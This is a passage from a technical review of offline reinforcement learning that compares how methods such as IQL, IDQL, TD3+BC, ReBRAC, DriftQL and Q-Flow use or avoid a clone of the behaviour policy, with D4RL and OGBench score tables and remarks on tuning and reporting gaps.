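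The step does not always replace a less certain estimate with a more certain one. If it raises the critics' mean by 3 and half the gap between them by 2, the lower bound rises by 1 even though the critics disagree more than before. The linear approximation behind the method is accurate only close to the starting point, but the step is not small at first. Zhang and colleagues start the distance parameter at 1 and reduce it to zero during training, so the earliest steps would have a length of about 1.4, when each component of an action typically runs from −1 to 1. The convergence proof also has a gap, because it treats two arbitrary Q-functions as if they were the two critics whose disagreement the step is supposed to reduce.

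Zhang and colleagues added the auxiliary policy to TD3+BC, an actor-critic method that keeps its actor close to the recorded actions without using a clone. They compared the learned Q-values with the discounted returns the agent earned from 1,000 randomly chosen states.

| Dataset | Q-value error, TD3+BC | Q-value error, with auxiliary policy | Score, TD3+BC | Score, with auxiliary policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
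| HalfCheetah, medium | 133 | 17 | 48.3 | 46.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 150 | 16 | 44.6 | 44.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 341 | 16 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| AntMaze, small | 86 | 54 | 78.6 | 95.0 |
| AntMaze, medium (play) | 110 | 79 | 10.6 | 87.4 |
| AntMaze, large (play) | 111 | 64 | 0.2 | 65.2 |

On HalfCheetah the Q-value error fell by around 90%, but the scores hardly changed. In the mazes it fell by 28% to 42%, and the two larger mazes went from near failure to success. Conservative Q-Learning had almost the same error as the auxiliary policy in the large maze (66) but scored only 15.8. The average size of the Q-value error evidently predicts the return poorly. An agent needs the right ranking of actions in each state, and a uniform overestimate leaves the ranking unchanged. This matters for any calculation of how a clone's error grows, because a large bias in Q may do no harm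 if it preserves the ranking, while a small one that changes it may ruin the policy.

The gains were smaller for Diffusion-QL, a stronger method whose actor is a diffusion model. Its average rose from 87.9 to 90.1 in locomotion and from 69.6 to 79.7 in the mazes. Zhang and colleagues used ten random seeds but did not report the spread across them, and some of their printed totals don't match the rows. They also did not vary the step length or the degree of pessimism, so it's unclear how sensitive the method is to either.

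### What the restrictions cost

Most of these methods need tuning, usually by running the resulting policies in the environment. Ghasemipour and colleagues report the best N for each of the harder tasks. Lyu and colleagues chose λ for each dataset from seven values. Chae and colleagues searched over both the critic's penalty and the actor's anchor, with full lists of six and eight values. The results of such runs aren't available in a real offline problem, so the best published scores overstate what a practitioner would get. The auxiliary policy's fixed settings avoid this tuning, at least on the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried.

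The methods differ in computation mostly because their critics must evaluate different numbers of actions. EMaQ's sweep used batches of 100 states, so N = 400 meant 40,000 sampled actions and, with eight critics, 320,000 evaluations per update. N = 5 needs 4,000 evaluations. Sampling from an autoregressive clone is also slow. MCQ draws far fewer samples, and took 30 seconds per 1,000 updates on one graphics card, against 38 for Conservative Q-Learning. FAC needs a density for each proposed action, which takes ten integration steps. The computation for an exact density also grows with the square of the number of action dimensions, so for humanoid and robotic-hand tasks Chae and colleagues switch to a random estimate, for which it grows only linearly. The auxiliary policy adds one gradient calculation per target.

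Lost improvement is the hardest drawback to measure. Suppose the clone is exact and, in some state, the behaviour policy gives the best action a probability of 5% and another action 50%. With five draws per target, only 23% of targets include the best action. Discrete BCQ with τ = 0.3 always excludes it. MCQ can learn its value through the ordinary target, but ten clone samples miss it 60% of the time, and the substitute target then lowers its value whenever the actor chooses it. FAC's dataset-wide threshold does not penalise the action, but its batch-adaptive threshold gives it a penalty weight of 0.9 whenever the recorded action in the batch is the common one. A rule lenient enough to keep this action will also keep an unsupported action to which an inexact clone assigns the same 5%.

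## Comparisons with methods that keep the clone out of the backup

An algorithm that computes its Bellman targets without a clone of the behaviour policy should avoid the errors a clone would introduce there. Several popular algorithms do this. Some use only recorded actions in the target, while others use the actor's actions, which can still be unsupported by the data.

### Implicit Q-learning

The simplest target without a clone takes the next action from the dataset too:

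Q(s, a) ← r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the recorded action at s′.

The behaviour policy chose a′, so this backup is a one-draw backup with a perfect clone, and both ε and ℓ are zero. But it learns the value of the behaviour policy, including the effect of that policy's mistakes.

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, turn this average into an approximate maximum by changing the loss. Ordinary squared error makes a network predict the mean of its targets. Their loss multiplies the squared error by τ when the target x lies above the prediction m, and by 1 − τ when it lies below. The best prediction is then the τ-expectile of x. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

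τ · E[ excess of x over m ] = (1 − τ) · E[ shortfall of x below m ].

At τ = 0.5, m is the mean. As τ approaches 1, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the excess must too, and m rises to the largest value x can take. It can't go higher, because the equation also makes m a weighted average of the values of x.

Suppose the behaviour policy takes an action worth 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes actions worth 0. For each expectile, the table gives the number of draws that a max-over-N backup with an exact clone would need to match it on average.

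| τ | Expectile | Equivalent draws N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 21 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 24 |

So τ does the job of N, without any samples from a model.

Applying this loss directly to the targets r + γ · Q(s′, a′) would overvalue actions that sometimes get lucky in a random environment. For example, an action that leads to a reward of 100 one time in ten and to nothing otherwise is worth 10, but the 0.9-expectile of its targets is 50. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) therefore uses two regressions. A value network V(s) favours good actions by fitting the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over recorded actions, where Q is the smaller of two critics' values. Each critic fits r + γ · V(s′) with ordinary squared error, which averages over the randomness in the environment.

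Kostrikov and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best supported action as τ approaches 1, and never exceeds it for smaller τ. In the one-state loop from earlier, IQL has p = 0. The critic's value for an unsupported action never enters a target, so the estimate settles at 100 whatever that value is.

The proof assumes that both regressions are exact. With continuous states, the network has to compare actions from similar states, just as a clone does. If the network treats two neighbouring states worth 0 and 100 as one, a 0.9-expectile values both at 90, as if a good action were available in each. Rare actions cause a related error. If the jackpot action occurs once in the data and happened to earn a high reward, the critic has no other outcomes to average it with, and the expectile favours the lucky result.

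IQL is also harder to train when τ is close to 1. Kostrikov and colleagues use 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for the mazes, and *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high τ cut IQL's total return by 16%. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses the expectile critic, to identify the better recorded actions for a flow policy.

### The clone at action selection

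IQL gets its policy in a separate step by fitting a Gaussian to the recorded actions, with weights that grow exponentially with Q − V. The critic's training doesn't involve this policy, so the critic can't adapt if the policy doesn't take the actions that V's estimates are based on.

*IDQL* (Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2023) derives the policy that V corresponds to. This policy multiplies the behaviour policy's probability for each action by τ if the action's value is above V and by 1 − τ if it is below, then rescales. With τ = 0.9, the probability of the best action in the example above rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If a state has two separate good actions, this policy has two peaks, and a Gaussian fits it badly.

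IDQL therefore brings a diffusion clone back, but only to propose N candidate actions, from which one is chosen using the critic. The chance that at least one candidate is unsupported is the same as in a max-over-N backup. IQL's critic doesn't protect against this, because its training never corrects the values of unrecorded actions.

Hansen-Estruch and colleagues varied the network inside the diffusion model that clones the behaviour policy. On two-dimensional test data, a plain network produced many outliers, and a residual network with layer normalisation produced fewer. With the residual network, D4RL scores rose with N, the number of actions sampled from the clone, in locomotion and changed little in the mazes. With the plain network, scores fell as N grew, most of all in the mazes. The fall suggests that the critic overrated some of the outliers, because a clone that was only too narrow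 would make scores level off. No clone sample entered the critic's training in either case, so a poor clone can evidently lower returns even when its errors don't pass through the Bellman backup.

Like IDQL, Chen and colleagues' SfBC picks among samples from a diffusion clone, but it also uses clone samples in its critic's targets. IDQL averaged 82.1 on the locomotion tasks and 79.1 on the AntMaze tasks, while SfBC averaged 75.6 and 74.2. This gap is about what one would expect if clone samples in the targets did mild harm. But SfBC also trains its critic in a few long rounds with an entirely different kind of target, so the five to seven points can't all be attributed to the clone.

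The gap between methods was larger when tuning was limited. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues compared published scores, which could involve any amount of tuning, with their own runs, which they limited to one tuned hyperparameter per group of tasks.

| Average score | Action in the target | Locomotion, published | Locomotion, limited tuning | AntMaze, published | AntMaze, limited tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
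| IQL | Recorded | 76.9 | 69.9 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| IDQL | Recorded | 82.1 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 73.2 |
| Diffusion-QL | Actor's | 87.9 | 82.4 | 69.8 | 36.1 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | Actor's | 77.6 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 30.0 |

The IDQL scores in the "published" columns are from the paper's own runs. In the mazes, the two methods that use an actor's actions in the backup target lost 40% or more of their score, while the two that use recorded actions lost less than 10%. Conservative Q-Learning, one of the two with large drops, has no clone, so the drops seem to come from backing up the values of generated actions, whether or not a clone generates them.

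### One round of improvement

IQL still feeds its improved values back into its own targets many thousands of times. The algorithm in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by learning the Q-function of the behaviour policy and improving the policy against it only once, under a constraint or penalty. It beat the published results of iterative algorithms on a large part of D4RL and was less sensitive to its hyperparameters.

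Brandfonbrener and colleagues argue that evaluating a new policy on old data gives high-variance estimates, and that repeatedly optimising against those estimates magnifies the problem. This is evidence against repeated optimisation regardless of where the target's actions come from. They also suspect that D4RL's environments and behaviour policies happen to suit a single round of policy improvement.

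A single round of policy improvement does badly when the behaviour policy rarely reaches the reward. Suppose the behaviour policy steps forwards or backwards at random in a long corridor, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.99. Fifty steps from the goal, the best policy's value is 0.61 and the behaviour policy's is 0.0008. Under the behaviour policy, the Q-values of stepping forwards and backwards differ by about 0.0002, so a tiny critic error can make the agent step backwards. Under the best policy they differ by 0.012, fifty times as much, but only repeated improvement can produce this larger gap.

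Kostrikov and colleagues compared a one-step method with IQL in a small U-shaped maze, using data with one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. The one-step values fell to almost zero away from the goal and gave a poor policy, while IQL's values with τ = 0.95 stayed close to the optimum. On D4RL locomotion the two methods scored about the same, 76.1 for one-step and 76.9 for IQL. In the four medium and large AntMaze tasks, the one-step method never scored above 0.3, while IQL scored between 40 and 71. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes cases in which iterative methods suffer less from exploited errors and generally fit better policies.

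The critic correction of Dong and colleagues is close to a single round of policy improvement. Their backup adds η · (Q_β − Q) to the usual target. Subtracting the Bellman equation for Q_β from the one for the corrected critic shows that the critic discounts improvements over the behaviour policy by γ/(1 + η) per step instead of γ. With η = 0.35 and γ = 0.99, this discount is 0.73, so the critic counts improvements only about four steps ahead. The correction doesn't need the diffusion clone that supplies its targets, since Q_β could be learned from the recorded next actions without cloning error.

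### Penalising distance from recorded actions

TD3+BC, introduced in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), makes a single change to the actor's update in a standard online algorithm. The actor maximises

λ · Q(s, π(s)) − ‖ π(s) − a ‖²,

where a is the recorded action and λ adjusts for the typical size of the Q-values. There is no generative model, and the result matched the best offline algorithms of its time on D4RL.

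TD3+BC still takes the target's next action from the actor, so extrapolation error can enter the backup. Its penalty also contains an implicit model of the behaviour policy. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) shows that averaging the penalty over the recorded actions in a state gives the squared distance to their mean, plus a constant. The model is a crude one, because the mean can be a bad action even when every recorded action is good. If some drivers pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the mean action steers into it. TD3+BC relies on the Q-values to move the actor away from that mean.

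In the comparison by Kostrikov and colleagues, TD3+BC nearly matched IQL in locomotion (75.3 against 76.9) but scored far lower in the mazes (27.3 against 63.0). ReBRAC, from *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), keeps TD3+BC's approach, adds later design choices, and is now one of the strongest methods without a clone.

### When new data arrive

*AWAC* (2020) also uses no behaviour model. Its actor imitates recorded actions, weighted by their estimated advantage. The paper argues against clones for agents that continue to learn online after offline training. New experience joins the dataset, so the policy that a clone should imitate keeps changing, and a clone that fits the new data poorly will keep the actor close to old behaviour. *AWAC* reports that methods with an explicit clone were far more conservative and made worse use of the new data.

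However, updating the clone did not help when Hansen-Estruch and colleagues later fine-tuned IDQL online in the AntMaze tasks. The score rose from 76.7 to 93.2 with the clone frozen and from 77.0 to 91.4 with the clone learning from the new data. IDQL's clone only proposes actions, though, so a stale one does less harm than a stale constraint would, and the original maze data may already contain every action the agent needs. In the same mazes, Kostrikov and colleagues found that AWAC averaged 18 both before and after a million online steps, while IQL went from 62 to 79.

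Methods without a clone can also lose performance when online learning begins. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) trained IQL, TD3+BC and a conservative method offline, then continued with Soft Actor-Critic. All three lost performance at the switch on a kitchen task and a door-opening task. Their own method kept its performance on all six tasks tested. It does use a behaviour model, a diffusion model of high-return recorded actions, to shape the slope of the critic.

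### A chain of actors

An actor that stays close to the data gives safe Bellman targets but little improvement, and the same actor normally has to both supply actions for the targets and act in the environment. Choi and colleagues separate these roles by training a chain of up to four actors. The first is a TD3+BC actor anchored to the recorded actions, and each later one is anchored to its predecessor. Only the first actor supplies actions for the targets, and the last one acts in the environment.

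The total horizon T sets how far a chain of actors may move from the data. Each of the K actors gets a step of T/K, and a larger step means a weaker anchor to the data. Choi and colleagues tested values of T between 0.05 and 40 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, with four seeds per setting. Plain TD3+BC did best at T = 1.5. Across the 108 combinations of dataset and horizon at the 12 larger values of T, TD3+BC had an average score below 20 in 53.7% of cases, compared with 25.0% for a chain of four actors.

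Part of this is expected, because at equal T the actor that feeds the backup in a four-actor chain takes a step a quarter the size of TD3+BC's. For T between 2.5 and 10, TD3+BC averaged 41.9, the chain's first actor 70.4 and its last actor 79.6. The first actor, which feeds the backup, therefore achieved about three quarters of the chain's gain over TD3+BC. The remaining 9 points are uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 24.

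A control experiment anchored all the later actors to the first one instead of to their predecessors. The two versions scored almost the same on average, but anchoring to predecessors scored anywhere from 25 points higher to 33 points lower, depending on the dataset.

Choi and colleagues also measured how far each actor's choices lay from the recorded next actions, using two seeds and five values of T. The chain's first actor was closer to those actions than TD3+BC's target actor was. In the four-actor chain, the last actor was typically 1.37 times as far from them as the first. When both methods' target actions were scored with the same TD3+BC critic, replacing the recorded next action with the chain's choice changed the target by a median of 38% less than replacing it with TD3+BC's choice.

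They caution that these distances don't show that either method has a more accurate critic. Root-mean-square distance also has the weakness, described earlier, of favouring an actor that outputs the average action. The wide range of workable horizons doesn't directly measure what a practitioner would gain, either. When Choi and colleagues chose T on two of the robots and tested on the third, the chain averaged 78.4 and TD3+BC averaged 74.8, but the chain was 9 points worse on HalfCheetah.

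Their experiments with IQL critics best separate the backup from the policy, because those critics never depend on the actor. On the expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, at T = 1.5, a single actor trained by IQL's weighted imitation kept a high return, but a single Gaussian actor trained to maximize the critic's values directly, with a penalty for straying from the data, failed. The two training rules scale T differently, so the penalty may have been too weak. Still, keeping unsupported actions out of the targets evidently doesn't stop an actor from finding actions that the trained critic overrates.

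### Scores in 2026

In *Drift Q-Learning*, Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues (2026) compare their method, DriftQL, with algorithms that use a clone in different ways or not at all. The table gives average scores, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Method | Use of a clone | D4RL mazes (6) | D4RL hand (12) | D4RL locomotion (9) | OGBench (50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | None | 57 | 53 | 82 | 23 |
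| ReBRAC | None | 78 | 59 | 90 | 31 |
| IDQL | Candidates when acting | 79 | 52 | 82 | 23 |
| Flow Q-Learning | Anchor for the actor | 84 | 52 | 63 | 44 |
| DriftQL | None | 84 | 50 | 81 | 54 |

ReBRAC leads on D4RL overall, with 76 against DriftQL's 72. On OGBench it is well behind Flow Q-Learning and DriftQL.

DriftQL trains one network that turns noise into an action. For each state it generates 32 actions, pulls them all towards the recorded action, pushes them away from one another and raises their Q-values. The pull is the same for every generated action, so its average over the dataset is directed towards the mean recorded action, as in TD3+BC, if clipping at the edges of the action range is ignored. The push depends only on the generated actions. The regulariser therefore contains no information about the shape of the behaviour policy beyond its mean, and any choice between separate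 good actions has to come from the critic. DriftQL still scores 54 on OGBench, so an accurate clone is probably not essential there.

*Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps an expressive flow model as the actor. A flow-matching loss keeps the actor close to the data, and a second value network, trained on partly generated samples, guides it towards better actions. The actor supplies the next action in the target. Q-Flow averages 54.4 on the same 50 OGBench tasks, level with DriftQL.

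Flow Actor-Critic's average of 60.3 on those tasks is higher, but only because of its perfect score on the 3×3 light-switching puzzle, where Q-Flow scored 49 and DriftQL 35. Over the other nine groups of tasks, Flow Actor-Critic averages 55.9, Q-Flow 55.0 and DriftQL 56.0, even though the three methods treat the behaviour policy very differently.

Training details can change the scores by much more than that. Doo and colleagues report a second set of results with larger ensembles of critics and more pessimistic value estimates. The table averages over the four maze environments that appear in both sets (large and giant mazes for the ant, medium and large mazes for the humanoid).

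| Method | Standard protocol | Advanced protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReBRAC | 32.8 | 57.8 |
| Flow Q-Learning | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| IFQL (flow version of IDQL) | 25.5 | 34.8 |
| Q-Flow | 55.0 | 56.8 |

Flow Q-Learning is ahead of ReBRAC under the standard protocol. Under the advanced protocol, ReBRAC is 20 points ahead of Flow Q-Learning and slightly ahead of Q-Flow. In the giant ant maze, ReBRAC scores 54 and Q-Flow 41, but Q-Flow beats ReBRAC on most of the manipulation tasks under both protocols.

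Tuning and copied baselines add more noise to these comparisons. Houssaini and colleagues took most or all of their OGBench baseline scores from earlier papers, as did Doo and colleagues. DriftQL tunes the strength of its regulariser separately for each environment, and in the large ant maze a value that was too small made the policy collapse late in training. For D4RL locomotion, Houssaini and colleagues had to run Flow Q-Learning themselves and got 63, while Chae and colleagues list 71.8 for nine locomotion datasets. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* found that dropping reward normalisation cut IQL's total return by 17%, and that a different policy learning rate cut it by 14%. Both drops are larger than IDQL's 13% advantage over IQL on D4RL.

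Houssaini and colleagues varied the behaviour policy by collecting new OGBench data in which 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions were uniformly random, so a faithful clone would have to copy more useless actions at each higher level. DriftQL did best at every level on a cube-moving task. In the large ant maze, ReBRAC did best at 20% and 30%, and DriftQL at 40%. Neither method has a separate clone, so the results are consistent with noisy data hurting cloning. But the random actions also changed the data that the critics learned from, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of cloning.

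More importantly, none of these OGBench tables includes a method such as BCQ or EMaQ, which samples from a clone in every backup. They compare methods that use a clone to anchor the actor or propose actions with methods that have no clone. On D4RL, IQL did far better than EMaQ in the medium and large mazes, but the two differ in their critics, policies and tuning as well as in the source of the target's actions. A fair test, which nobody seems to have run, would train one critic with expectiles on recorded actions and another with a max-over-N backup, choose τ and N so that both estimate a similar maximum, and use the same clone to act with each. Any difference in return would then come from the targets.
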